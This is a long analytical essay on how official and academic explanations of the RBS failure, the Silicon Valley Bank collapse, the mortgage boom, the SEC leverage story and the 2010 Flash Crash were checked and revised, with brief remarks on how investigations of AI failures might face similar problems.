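In its full report, *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011), the Financial Services Authority (FSA) blamed the bank's management and board for a series of poor decisions. The most striking was the 2007 purchase of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, which had given RBS only "two lever arch folders and a CD" of information beforehand. The FSA did not punish anyone at the top of RBS, because the law did not make managers liable for a bank's failure and a bad commercial judgement was not in itself an offence.

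The FSA also admitted that it had given low priority to checking whether banks had enough cash, and had challenged RBS's managers too little. It cited a 2005 letter in which its chairman at the time assured Tony Blair, the prime minister, that the FSA used only a fraction of the resources American regulators used to supervise banks of similar size.

Parts of the report still excused the FSA. Adair Turner, its chairman in 2011, wrote in his foreword that the FSA's approach had reflected mistaken beliefs held around the world and political demands for "light touch" regulation. Both claims are probably true, and they spread the blame beyond the FSA. Turner had joined in September 2008, when RBS was already beyond saving, so he could admit the FSA's earlier mistakes with little damage to his own reputation.

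The committee was harsher, calling the FSA's failure to stop the ABN AMRO purchase a "serious misjudgment" and its biggest fault, according to The Herald. The FSA had pointed out that RBS did not need its formal approval, but conceded that it could "arguably" have blocked the deal by less direct means. MPs had their own reason to emphasise the regulator's mistakes, since politicians had demanded light-touch regulation.

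The reviewers also told the public about a change to the text. Under a British practice called Maxwellisation, people criticised in a report can respond before publication. The Independent's *Criticism of Sir Fred Goodwin removed from FSA report* says that, after lawyers for the RBS chief executive complained, the FSA dropped a line about his lack of experience to run an international bank. Knight told MPs about the cut and defended it, arguing that the line amounted to a charge of incompetence for which the FSA had given no evidence. City A.M.'s *FSA removed Sir Fred criticism* quotes him as calling it "a fair change". Without an outsider who knew about the draft, the public would have had to trust the FSA about the change, or would never have heard of it.

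Andrew Tyrie, the committee's chairman, said the reviewers had greatly improved the report's content and objectivity, according to UK Parliament's *FSA should have intervened in RBS takeover of ABN AMRO*. He was praising his own appointees, but the committee did use the method again. When it demanded a report on HBOS, another British bank that had failed in 2008, it planned to have advisers oversee the drafting, according to UK Parliament's *Committee intends to appoint advisors to oversee FSA HBOS report* (2012). The advisers persuaded the regulators to commission a separate lawyer, Andrew Green, to examine their enforcement decisions, according to Finextra's *MPs say FCA should lose enforcement powers after Hbos failures*, whereas in the RBS case the FSA had explained its own decision not to punish anyone.

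### The IMF's standing evaluators

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors its member countries' economies, already had an office for examining its own mistakes. The Independent Evaluation Office reports to the executive board, which represents the member governments, and is independent of the managers whose work it judges. In February 2011 it published an evaluation of the IMF's warnings from 2004 to 2007. The evaluation found that the IMF had given few clear warnings and had often praised the American financial system. It attributed this to groupthink and a belief that a major crisis in a large rich economy was unlikely. It also found that some staff feared that disagreeing with the prevailing view would harm their careers.

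These evaluators worked for an office set up in 2001, so nobody had chosen them with the 2008 crisis in mind. Their weak point was that they reported to a board that included the American and British governments.

### Two accounts of Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a California bank that served technology companies, failed in March 2023. It had invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lost value when the Federal Reserve raised interest rates. According to The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*, 94 per cent of the bank's deposits were uninsured, and customers withdrew more than $40 billion in one day.

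Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, ordered a review three days after regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank, and internal staff finished it in less than seven weeks. In his covering letter, published by the Federal Reserve (2023), Barr blamed "a textbook case of mismanagement" at the bank and supervisors who had not acted forcefully enough. The review also listed the looser rules for mid-sized banks that followed a 2018 law among the causes. The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* objected that the Federal Reserve should have named inflation and its own interest-rate rises instead. As in 2010, the Federal Reserve had preferred to explain the failure by regulation rather than by interest rates.

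Barr called the review "unflinching", but his staff left out the embarrassing fact that Greg Becker, SVB's chief executive, had sat on the board of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which supervised SVB. Aaron Klein of the Brookings Institution complained about the omission in American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*. Michelle Bowman, another Federal Reserve governor, objected in a June 2023 speech on the Federal Reserve's website that the report was the work of one Board member, and that the others had not been able to contribute to it or review it before publication.

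The next review did not depend on either of them, because the law requires the Federal Reserve's inspector general to investigate when a bank's failure causes a large loss to the deposit insurance fund (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023). The inspector general's office found that supervisors had not adapted as SVB grew and had not scrutinised the danger from rising interest rates. They did not downgrade the bank's overall rating until August 2022 (ABA Banking Journal, 2023). These findings supported Barr's criticism of the supervisors.

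Bowman later took over Barr's job. In early 2026 she had the Federal Reserve hire Starling Trust Sciences, a small firm that sells risk-management software, for another review. The choice raised doubts about Starling's independence because Randal Quarles, who had led the loosening of the rules as an earlier vice chair, had done work for Starling, and Bowman had voted for the changes. In a February letter on the website of the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Democratic senators suggested that the review might be an attempt to shift blame away from those changes. A July letter on the same website cited reports that Starling was trying to negotiate better terms for its contract with the Federal Reserve while it was judging the Federal Reserve's staff.

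Starling sought evidence that the earlier reviews had lacked. Its founder, Stephen Scott, told American Banker that he had interviewed several of SVB's independent directors. Several former Federal Reserve employees refused to speak to him.

*Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings* (Bowman, 2026) announced the first results on 18 September 2026, but the Federal Reserve did not release the full report. According to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026), the review found that supervisors knew or should have known about SVB's main weaknesses by March 2022, but were afraid to act unless they were certain and were unclear about who had the authority to decide. The review also found that neither the 2018 changes nor any instruction from Quarles had caused the delay.

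The explanation of the delay is plausible, and it is unflattering to the Federal Reserve. But even if the 2018 changes did not slow the supervisors down, they may have allowed SVB to take risks that stricter rules would have prevented. Quarles left the job in October 2021, before the danger was most apparent, which makes a direct instruction from him less likely but does not rule out that he influenced how supervisors behaved.

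Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, said the review appeared to "rewrite history". In October she asked who had let some outside experts see the report early (Hill, 2026, *Warren Presses Fed For Details Of Early SVB Report Access*). Bowman was already using the findings. In a speech in Bangkok, she criticised international regulators for relying on "incomplete reports" written soon after the failure (The Ritz Herald, *Fed's Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons*).

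Barr and Bowman largely agreed about what happened at the bank. They disagreed about the 2018 changes, and each ordered a review whose conclusion on that point fitted their own policy.

### Which checks worked

The RBS reviewers, the IMF's evaluators and the Federal Reserve's inspector general all made substantive checks. None of them owed their appointment to the officials whose conduct was in question, and all could see internal files. The RBS arrangement is the best documented of the three. The FSA had not intended to publish its detailed findings, but it eventually published a long criticism of itself, mainly because of pressure the committee applied before it appointed any reviewers. The courts and Congress also corrected the Federal Reserve's account of its lending, but much of the evidence came too late for the FCIC.

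The Starling review has so far only made an account look checked. Bowman commissioned it, announced its findings and decided how much to release. Starling may well have been right about the supervisors, but nobody can compare Bowman's summary with the evidence until the Federal Reserve publishes the full report. Anyone could read Barr's review, which is how Klein could notice that Becker was missing from it, but no outsider had checked it before publication. It also matters who chose the checker and who can read the results when a company investigates its own AI agents, as OpenAI did in 2026.

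## How economists revised their explanations of the mortgage boom, 2009 to 2021

Academic economists had less to protect than regulators did, and they criticised one another in public. Even so, they took about a decade to establish who had borrowed during the mortgage boom and who had defaulted. In 2021 they were still arguing about why lenders had offered so much credit.

### Lending by neighbourhood

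In *The Consequences of Mortgage Credit Expansion*, Mian and Sufi (2009) considered three possible reasons for the surge in lending to people with weak credit records between 2002 and 2005. The borrowers' incomes might have improved. Lenders might have become more willing to take risks, for example because they could quickly sell the loans. Or lenders might have expected house prices to keep rising, which would limit their losses if a borrower stopped paying.

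To choose between these explanations, Mian and Sufi compared ZIP codes, the American postal districts, within the same county. They took yearly totals of debt and missed payments from the credit bureau Equifax, new loans from lenders' reports under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, and residents' incomes from tax records. Their main sample of 3,014 ZIP codes held more than 45 per cent of the country's home debt. They ranked ZIP codes by the share of residents with credit scores below 660 in 1996, so that the boom could not affect the ranking. Pinto had also used a cutoff of 660, but Mian and Sufi applied it to residents instead of loans, which avoided the argument over which mortgages were subprime.

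From 2002 to 2005, the number of home-purchase loans grew almost 35 percentage points more in low-score neighbourhoods than in high-score ones, although incomes in the low-score neighbourhoods were falling behind. In 26 of them, average income fell, yet annual growth in lending was 12 per cent higher than in high-score neighbourhoods with rising incomes in the same counties. This was the only period in the 18 years Mian and Sufi studied when credit grew faster in places where incomes grew more slowly, so rising incomes are a very poor explanation for the boom.

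An economist who compared whole cities would have concluded the opposite, because cities where many residents had low credit scores had faster income growth in those years. Most of the gains went to residents with higher scores.

The evidence that lenders had become more willing to lend was better. From 1996 to 2002, lenders sold about 30 per cent of new mortgages to private buyers instead of the GSEs. By 2005 the share was almost 60 per cent, and it had risen most in neighbourhoods with low credit scores.

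To test whether lenders were simply counting on higher prices, Mian and Sufi looked at places such as Wichita, Kansas, where builders can easily add houses. Prices in such places rarely rise much faster than construction costs, so lenders had little reason to expect a price boom. Prices there barely outpaced inflation, but lending still grew fastest in neighbourhoods with low credit scores. This is good evidence that expectations of rising prices were not the only cause, though we can't tell from it how much they added where prices soared.

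Mian and Sufi had already revised their conclusion once. In the first version of their paper (2008), they called carelessness by lenders who sold their loans "a main culprit" for the crisis. In the published article, they wrote that their results only hinted at this and asked for more research.

### Borrowing and defaults across incomes

Their finding supported the simple story that banks had lent recklessly to poor people who then couldn't repay. Adelino, Schoar and Severino (2016) disputed that story in *Loan Originations and Defaults in the Mortgage Crisis*. They found that lenders had hardly changed how they divided new home-purchase credit among borrowers. The richest fifth of home buyers received 34 per cent of it in 2002 and 36 per cent in 2006, while the poorest fifth received about 11 per cent in both years. Borrowers with credit scores below 660 received 17 or 18 per cent from 2003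 to 2006.

Both findings can be true because lending in poorer neighbourhoods started so low that its rapid growth added little to the total. Lending in the poorest quarter of ZIP codes grew by about 16 per cent a year, twice as fast as in the richest quarter. But the average mortgage in the poorest quarter was about $97,000 in 2002, compared with more than $246,000 in the richest, and fewer residents took one out.

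Adelino and colleagues then added up the money in loans that became at least 90 days late within three years, grouped by the borrowers' credit scores.

| Credit score | Share of delinquent debt, 2003 loans | Share of delinquent debt, 2006 loans |
|---|---|---|
| Below 660 | 71% | 39% |
| 660 to 720 | 20% | 38% |
| Above 720 | 9% | 23% |

These shares do not mean that low-score borrowers defaulted less in the crisis, because the delinquency rate for all loans rose from 3.7 per cent for loans made in 2003 to 18 per cent for loans made in 2006. If the delinquency rate by value matched the rate by number of loans, delinquent debt among borrowers with scores below 660 rose from about $2.60 to $7 for every $100 lent to everyone. Among borrowers above 720, it rose from about 33 cents to just over $4. The low-score group still owed more of the delinquent debt, but the increase was proportionally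 far larger among borrowers whom lenders considered safe.

Adelino and colleagues also thought that Mian and Sufi had drawn the wrong conclusion from their neighbourhood totals. Lending in a ZIP code can double because each buyer borrows twice as much or because twice as many houses are sold, but only larger loans put more debt on each household. When they separated the two, they found that the average loan had grown in step with residents' incomes. The pattern Mian and Sufi had found came entirely from the number of loans, which rose partly because people were buying and quickly reselling houses.

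Adelino and colleagues preferred an explanation based on expectations. In the working-paper version, they described home buyers and lenders who believed that prices would keep rising, and borrowers who defaulted once prices dropped. The locations of the defaults fit this well. Borrowers with credit scores above 660 in the half of ZIP codes where prices had risen fastest accounted for 51 per cent of the delinquent debt from 2006 loans. But Adelino and colleagues did not try to establish what had pushed prices up. Easier credit could have raised them, with middle-class buyers then borrowing more to keep up.

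### The argument over overstated incomes

Some of the evidence from Adelino and colleagues relied on the incomes buyers gave on their mortgage applications. In *Fraudulent Income Overstatement on Mortgage Applications During the Credit Expansion of 2002 to 2005*, Mian and Sufi (2017) replied that many of those incomes were false. Adjusted for inflation, buyers' incomes on the applications grew by 3.7 per cent a year during the boom, while in a Census Bureau survey the incomes of people who had just bought a house with a mortgage fell by more than 0.5 per cent a year.

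Adelino and colleagues had suggested that buyers in poor neighbourhoods were richer than existing residents, as buyers usually are. Mian and Sufi reasoned that if richer people had been moving in, incomes should have risen. But the neighbourhoods with the largest gap between incomes on mortgage applications and incomes in tax records had slower income growth afterwards, and their default rates soared. Newcomers also had no better credit scores than existing residents. Other researchers had matched loan records against independent sources to find borrowers who hid a second mortgage or falsely claimed that they would live in the house, and these misstatements were more common in the same neighbourhoods.

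Mian and Sufi also found a mistake in the calculation of average loan size. Suppose every buyer in a ZIP code has one $100,000 mortgage in 2002, and by 2005 every buyer also has a second mortgage of $20,000. Each household now owes $120,000, but counting the two loans separately makes the average mortgage fall to $60,000. Second mortgages had spread fastest where incomes were growing slowly. When Mian and Sufi combined the loans on each house, they found that borrowing per house had grown more in those places, the opposite of Adelino and colleagues' result.

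Mian and Sufi were probably right about the incomes, because home buyers had much more reason to exaggerate to a lender than to the Census Bureau. But in a 2015 reply to an earlier version of the criticism, Adelino and colleagues maintained that overstated incomes did not drive any of their results. This is clearly true of the table above, which is based on credit scores and missed payments.

The two sides had also moved closer together. In 2014 Mian and Sufi had written that credit for risky borrowers "kicked off an explosion in household debt". But in 2017 they wrote that lending to low-score neighbourhoods "cannot directly explain the rise in aggregate household debt", and that their 2009 article had never claimed it could. They still argued that if people whom banks used to reject could suddenly borrow while their incomes were falling, lenders must have changed their behaviour, and that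 the change probably affected everyone else's borrowing too.

### From new loans to debt outstanding

Foote, Loewenstein and Willen (2021), in *Cross-Sectional Patterns of Mortgage Debt during the Housing Boom*, showed that both teams had studied new loans but left out the repayment of old ones. If a family buys a house with a $200,000 mortgage and the seller uses the money to pay off a $150,000 mortgage, new lending is $200,000, but outstanding debt rises by only $50,000.

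To follow the debt itself, they used a 5 per cent sample of Equifax credit histories held by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which lists each person's balances and when each loan ends. They checked it against a Federal Reserve survey of almost 4,500 households, which covers far fewer people but records their incomes. In the survey, the poorest fifth of households owed 5.6 per cent of mortgage debt in 2001 and 5 per cent in 2007, while the richest fifth owed 48 per cent and then 46 per cent. The credit histories gave much the same result. More people had taken out new loans in low-income areas, but the number of loans ending there had risen by as much, so low-income households had not become more likely to have a mortgage relative to richer ones.

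Foote and colleagues also had a theory consistent with both earlier results. In their model, expected house prices rise or interest rates fall, and lenders relax their rules in response. Looser lending standards alone would have raised poorer households' share of the debt. If everyone had expected higher prices under the old standards, that share would have fallen, because fewer poorer households could have qualified for the larger loans. The shares stayed the same, so both must have happened. On this view, subprime loans let poorer households keep pace with richer ones, who could borrow more without them.

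This is the best evidence on how the debt was spread, because it measures what people owed. The theory about causes is weaker, because a model can show that a combination of events would produce the observed pattern, but not that it is the only combination that would. The model also doesn't establish whether optimism or cheap money came first. The three economists worked for regional Federal Reserve banks, and the Fed had a stake in that question because Taylor had blamed its interest rates for the boom. They still kept low rates as one possible trigger.

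Subprime lending still mattered to the panic, even though the share of debt was stable. Foote and colleagues cite research showing that for every dollar lost on subprime defaults, investors lost more than two dollars on top-rated CDOs that merely tracked subprime bonds.

### Griffin and the evidence of fraud

In 2012, Foote, Gerardi and Willen argued against the claim that insiders deceived investors. Griffin (2021) defended that claim in *Ten Years of Evidence*, a review of research on fraud. He drew on more than 80 papers and on settlements between 11 banks and the Justice Department, according to UT Austin's *Lending Fraud Could Wreck Economy Again* (2020).

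Griffin's main figure, from his earlier research with Gonzalo Maturana, is that 48.8 per cent of loans in private-label securities misstated at least one of the value of the house, the existence of a second mortgage, or whether the owner would live there. About 10 per cent of loans had an undisclosed second mortgage and about 7 per cent misstated who would live in the house. Both are fairly clear falsehoods, and other researchers found similar rates using different data. The remaining 30 or more points must come from inflated appraisals alone, which Griffin and Maturana identified by comparing each appraisal with a computer estimate of the house's value. An appraiser can be wrong without lying, so the total depends partly on how large an error counts as fraud.

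There is strong evidence that investors were deceived. They did not demand higher returns on bonds with more misreported loans, so they probably didn't know about the misreporting. The banks often did know, and acknowledged in the settlements that they had paid outside firms to check samples of loans and then put loans that failed into the bonds anyway. By Griffin's count, banks have paid at least $137 billion in public settlements over such securities. However, many banks also kept mortgage securities that later ruined them, which suggests that the people who packaged the bonds did not foresee how badly the bonds would do.

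Griffin went further and argued that fraud helped to cause the boom and the crash. A chart from the American Economic Association shows the kind of evidence he relied on. Between 2007 and 2010, house prices fell by 44.6 per cent on average in California ZIP codes where fraudulent loans made up more than 15 per cent of lending, and by 5.4 per cent where they made up less than 3 per cent. But a buyer who falsely claims he will live in a house is often a speculator, and neighbourhoods full of speculators would have had a boom and a crash even if everyone had filled in the forms honestly.

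Griffin acknowledged that most of the studies lacked strong tests of causation and that he was reasoning from the pattern as a whole. He also disclosed a large financial interest, since he owned a consulting firm that had worked on such cases for the Justice Department and others, and a second company that was suing banks over mortgage fraud. That interest is a reason to check how he chose and combined the studies, but it doesn't affect what banks admitted in their settlements.

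### An error that public figures could have corrected

In August 2008 Lee Pickard, who had run the SEC's market regulation division in the 1970s, blamed the investment banks' heavy borrowing on a 2004 change to the SEC's rules. He wrote in a trade newspaper that the old rule had limited a firm's debt to about 12 times its net capital, a measure of the money it could raise quickly. That October the New York Times reported that the ratio at Bear Stearns had risen to 33 to 1 after the change. It looked as if the SEC had let the banks nearly triple their borrowing, and several well-known economists and law professors repeated the story as fact.

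The limit of 12 was on the ratio of a broker's unsecured debt to its net capital, while the figure of 33 was the ratio of a whole company's borrowing to its shareholders' money. The big firms weren't subject to the limit of 12 anyway, because they followed an alternative test based on how much their customers owed them. In April 2009 Erik Sirri, who had Pickard's old job, said publicly that the SEC had not removed any limit on leverage in 2004. A few months later the GAO reported that three of the four big investment banks it examined had assets of at least 28 times their equity at the end of 1998, a higher ratio than at the end of 2006.

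Andrew Lo, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recounted the story in a 2012 review of 21 books about the crisis and showed that the banks' published accounts contradicted it. He suspected that people had believed the story because it was plausible, and noted that the New York Times had still not corrected its articles as of October 2011.

Lo's correction needed a small amendment. The Baseline Scenario's *What Did the SEC Really Do in 2004?* (2012) objected that Sirri's denial was true "only in a very narrow sense", because the SEC changed how the firms calculated their net capital. The journalist Bethany McLean, quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Debunking the Myth That an SEC Capital Rule Change Helped Cause the Crisis* (2012), answered that the requirement did not constrain the firms. Bear Stearns held seven times the capital that the SEC required in 2006 and 2007.

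That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because by then the firms were using the new, easier calculation. The ratios from 1998 are better evidence because they predate the change. They show that the banks could borrow nearly 30 times their capital under the old rule, so the new rule wasn't necessary for borrowing on that scale. It may still have helped some firms borrow even more in 2007.

### Why the answers came so late

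Unlike the people who corrected the story about the SEC, the mortgage researchers needed special access to data, because no single source had a borrower's income, credit score and payment record together. The public disclosure data listed the applicant's income but not the credit score or whether the borrower later defaulted, and until 2004 they did not distinguish first from second mortgages. Commercial databases had credit scores and payment records but not incomes.

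Researchers therefore matched the sources by ZIP code and used the neighbourhood's average income to estimate the borrower's. The two teams disagreed largely about whether this average or the income on the loan application was the better estimate. A dataset linking borrowers' tax returns to their loans would probably have settled the dispute quickly.

The private databases were also incomplete. Adelino and colleagues had a 5 per cent sample of one that covered about 60 per cent of prime loans. Its coverage of subprime loans rose from only 30 per cent at the start to nearly 50 per cent by the end. That increase would have made the subprime share of defaults appear to rise, so it can't explain why the share fell. They also checked their results against a second database, which had about 90 per cent of the loans in private-label securities.

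Most of the main findings came years after Congress passed Dodd-Frank in 2010, even counting from when each paper first circulated.

| Finding | First version | Journal article | First version compared with Dodd-Frank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mian and Sufi: credit grew fastest in low-score neighbourhoods | 2008 | 2009 | 2 years before |
| Adelino and colleagues: borrowing and defaults rose across incomes | 2014 | 2016 | 4 years after |
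| Mian and Sufi: applicants overstated their incomes | 2015 | 2017 | 5 years after |
| Foote and colleagues: shares of outstanding debt stayed stable | 2016 | 2021 | 6 years after |
| Griffin: review of the evidence on fraud | 2020 | 2021 | 10 years after |

Congress had only the first of these when it was writing the law. Adelino and colleagues argued that the order mattered, because the early research supported stricter checks on risky borrowers, while theirs supported limiting the build-up of debt among all households. The delay also protected people who had broken the law. In *Fraud Revealed as Key to Financial Crash*, Brooks quotes Griffin as saying that it was too late to sue by the time researchers understood much of the fraud.

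### What economists agreed on by 2021

In *Housing Markets*, their slides for a ten-year review of the crisis, Adelino, Schoar and Severino (2018) announced a "new consensus" that it had been a middle-class crisis, not a subprime one. The claim was premature, since Griffin wrote in 2020 that economists still had not agreed on the causes.

However, economists had largely come to accept that lending standards fell, that new lending grew fastest in poorer neighbourhoods, that debt nevertheless grew at every income level, and that misreporting was common in private-label loans. These facts undermine any account that attributes the whole boom to loans to poor or risky borrowers, whether its author blames those loans on Wall Street or, like Wallison, on the government.

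The remaining dispute is mostly about what came first. Mian and Sufi think lenders' new willingness to lend drove up house prices. Adelino and colleagues put more weight on expectations of higher prices, and Foote and colleagues treat looser lending as a response to those expectations. Griffin thinks fraud helped increase the supply of credit. These positions are partly compatible, because lenders who expect prices to rise have less reason to check whether a borrower is lying.

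Different kinds of evidence changed economists' views on different points. They ruled out rising incomes as the explanation by comparing neighbourhoods within a county, and found the misreporting by matching loan records. New data on what people owed, more than any better test, showed that debt had not shifted towards the poor.

### Which delays would recur after an AI failure

Scattered records would be a problem again after a large AI failure. The developer may have the model and its test results, the company that deployed it may have the agent's transcripts and permissions, and the victim would have the logs of what happened to its computers. An outside researcher might have none of these, just as economists couldn't see the banks' own loan checks until the lawsuits. If each firm released only summaries, researchers would have to guess how they were connected, as economists did with average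 incomes.

Economists in 2014 could still study records of loans made in 2003. After an AI failure, the developer could withdraw the model within days, for good safety reasons. If it later deleted the model, the delay could become permanent, because nobody could examine the model's behaviour. Researchers need the original because a newer version may behave differently.

AI researchers might have a large advantage over economists if the model and the records survive, because they could run the system again with one condition changed. Mian and Sufi had to find places like Wichita because nobody could repeat the boom without the expectation of rising prices. Rerunning a system could replace years of argument over imperfect comparisons, though it would be much harder to recreate a failure that involved many firms' systems and the people reacting to them. It also wouldn't stop an early mistake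 from spreading. Prominent economists repeated the story about the SEC even though the figures that disproved it were public before Pickard wrote his article.

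## The Flash Crash of May 2010: a failure of automated trading with competing explanations

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by about 5 per cent in five minutes and recovered most of the loss within a quarter of an hour. No news can explain either move. Computers logged almost every trade, so investigators had far better records than anyone had of the mortgage boom, but they still produced several explanations. Later research narrowed the disagreement but has not resolved it.

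### Thirty-six minutes on 6 May

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of 500 large American companies. Its buyer gains or loses $50 for every point the index moves, so in May 2010 one contract was worth about $55,000. An investor who owns many shares and fears a fall can sell E-minis as insurance, without selling the shares. All E-minis trade on one electronic exchange in Chicago, run by CME Group, while shares trade on many competing exchanges.

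An exchange keeps a list, called the order book, of the prices at which traders have offered to buy and sell. Someone who wants to sell immediately takes the highest offer to buy, then the next highest. If sellers use up those offers faster than buyers add new ones, the price drops.

Most of the timeline comes from *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes it at length. The index figures are from slides that the SEC and CFTC (2010) prepared for a joint meeting that month.

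| Time (New York) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:00 | The S&P 500 is down 1.8% on the day, amid worry about Greece's debts |
| 2:32 | A fund company starts an automated program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth $4.1 billion |
| 2:40 | The S&P 500 is down 4.4% |
| 2:42 | E-mini prices begin to plunge |
| 2:45:28 | Buyers' offers cover fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the morning's level; the exchange's computer pauses E-mini trading |
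| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the E-mini starts to recover |
| 2:45 to 2:47 | The S&P 500 reaches its low, down 8.6% |
| 2:49 | Accenture, a consulting firm that traded at $39.98 three minutes earlier, trades at one cent |
| 2:50 | Accenture is back at $39.51 |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its level before the plunge |

Accenture could trade at a cent because some traders kept token offers to buy in the order book at absurd prices, never expecting anyone to accept them. When the real offers ran out, automatic orders to sell at any price were matched with the token ones. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 level. Many of these trades involved small investors' orders, and exchanges later cancelled many of the trades.

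The Dow Jones index of leading companies fell 600 points in five minutes, according to a later Justice Department release republished by Mondo Visione. Press accounts often say it lost 1,000 points in under five minutes, but that was roughly its whole loss for the day at the lowest point, and it had already fallen 3.9 per cent by 2:40 p.m. The crash briefly wiped out nearly $1 trillion in market value (UC Santa Cruz, 2016). The Dow closed 348 points down (Los Angeles Times, 2015).

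### The sale of 75,000 contracts

The regulators published preliminary findings twelve days after the crash and their joint report on 1 October 2010, according to the CFTC (2010). They blamed an anxious market with few buyers, combined with the sale that began at 2:32. The seller, which they didn't name, was Waddell & Reed, a Kansas fund company that wanted to protect the shares it held against a fall.

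Its program tried to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts that had traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how fast it had to sell. If 20,000 contracts traded in one minute, it aimed to sell 1,800 in the next. If panic raised trading to 60,000, it aimed to sell 5,400. Fast traders can raise volume by passing the same contracts back and forth, even when few people want to own them. A rule based on volume can therefore speed up selling just when buyers are scarce.

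According to the regulators, high-speed traders and other buyers absorbed the first sales. Some of these buyers were arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between equivalent assets. They bought E-minis and immediately sold the matching shares, which spread the fall from Chicago's futures market to the share market. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts for $1.9 billion. Mother Jones (2010) said the crash "was caused by a large sell order", although it also mentioned Greece.

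CME Group (2010) objected the same day. The sale made up 1.3 per cent of that day's E-mini trading, and Waddell & Reed did more than half of it while prices were rising again. In the three and a half minutes when prices fell fastest, the firm made less than 5 per cent of all sales. CME also said that the orders were legitimate and that its own systems had worked as designed. It had an obvious interest in saying so, since the regulators had concluded that the crash began in its market.

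CME's figures are compatible with the regulators', which also imply that more than half of the sale came after the low. But the day's total volume is a poor basis for judging the sale's effect. Kirilenko and his co-authors compared investors who were reducing their holdings with those who were adding to them. Between 2:32 and 2:45, the first group sold 33,944 more contracts than the second group bought, almost exactly the number that Waddell & Reed's program sold in those minutes. Without the program, the two groups' trades would have roughly balanced if everyone else had behaved the same way. That assumption can't be checked, but the match is the best evidence that the sale was a but-for cause.

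CME's point about the last few minutes is harder to answer, because prices fell fastest when the program made less than 5% of the sales. The regulators also needed to explain why other traders were selling or had stopped buying.

### The high-speed traders

Kirilenko and colleagues studied the other sellers using confidential exchange records that identified the account on each side of every trade from 3 to 6 May. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by behaviour. Some accounts bought and sold all day but never held much for long. They called the 16 most active of these high-frequency traders and the rest market makers. On the three days before the crash, the high-frequency traders accounted for about 34 per cent of trading.

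Neither group could have absorbed the sale. The high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the market makers never held more than 1,500. Shortly before the pause, the high-frequency traders quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and prices dropped further.

The four economists then tested whether these traders had changed their behaviour by comparing how each group's holdings moved with prices, second by second, during the crash and on the three earlier days. The market makers' pattern changed. The high-frequency traders' pattern barely changed while prices fell, so they seem to have traded on 6 May roughly as they usually did.

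High-frequency traders didn't panic, but their ordinary way of trading may be harmful when buyers are scarce. On normal days they did 58 per cent of the immediate buying just before the price ticked up and 15 per cent just after, which suggests that they took other people's offers moments before those went out of date. The economists' wording on causes became more cautious over the years. *The Flash Crash*, in a 2011 draft (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2011), concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. A 2014 draft of the same paper, first circulated as Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), said that they "contributed to it". The published article describes their behaviour without inferring causes, because trading and prices affect each other at the same time.

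The paper also offers less independent support for the joint report than it appears to. All four researchers had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, and the regulators had based part of their account of the E-mini on the paper's first version.

### The charges against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded from his home near Heathrow Airport. The US Justice Department had charged him with 22 counts of fraud, manipulation and spoofing, which means placing an order while intending to cancel it before anyone accepts it.

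According to the charges, Sarao's program typically placed sell orders for 600 E-minis at each of four prices a little above the market, 2,400 contracts in all, and moved them as the price changed so that they would not be filled. Other traders would see what looked like heavy selling and lower their own prices, and Sarao could profit from the change. He used the program on 6 May and on other days.

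Regulators spent five months investigating the crash in 2010 without mentioning Navinder Sarao. The law firm Hagens Berman credits the later case against him to an outside tip from a whistleblower it represented. The firm has a commercial interest in publicising its clients' success, but an outside tip would explain why the case came so late. The records existed in 2010, but investigators looking for one huge sale had little reason to search them for orders that never became trades.

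Accounts differed in how strongly they linked Sarao to the crash. In its press release, the CFTC (2015) said that his conduct "contributed to the market conditions" that led to the crash, which is consistent with the joint report. In its formal complaint, quoted in the magazine Nautilus, the agency went further and alleged that he had "directly contributed" to the crash. Reuters' *U.K. trader charged with role in sparking the 2010 'flash crash'* (2015) said he was charged with helping to spark it. By September, when the indictment became public, Spokane Public Radio (2015) reported that prosecutors said his manipulation had "triggered" it. The public, which in 2010 had heard about a clumsy but lawful sale by a fund company in Kansas, was now hearing about a rogue trader in a London suburb.

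CME used the occasion to defend itself again, stating that it and the regulators had concluded after the crash that the futures market did not cause it (CME Group, 2015). That was misleading, because the joint report had said that the triggering sale took place in that market.

Prosecutors need a defendant who broke the law, so a criminal case was never going to examine Waddell & Reed's program or the exchanges' rules. Sarao later pleaded guilty and, according to the Department of Justice, admitted making at least $12.8 million illegally. Because he pleaded guilty, there was no trial at which his lawyers could have challenged the government's claim about the crash. His plea established that he had spoofed the market, but not that the government's claim was correct.

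### Doubts about Sarao's role

Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, tested the claim with data on every change to the first ten price levels of the E-mini order book, timed to the millisecond. They found an unusual surplus of sell orders that afternoon at the fifth price level and beyond, roughly where Sarao's program worked, but buy and sell orders closest to the market price were fairly balanced.

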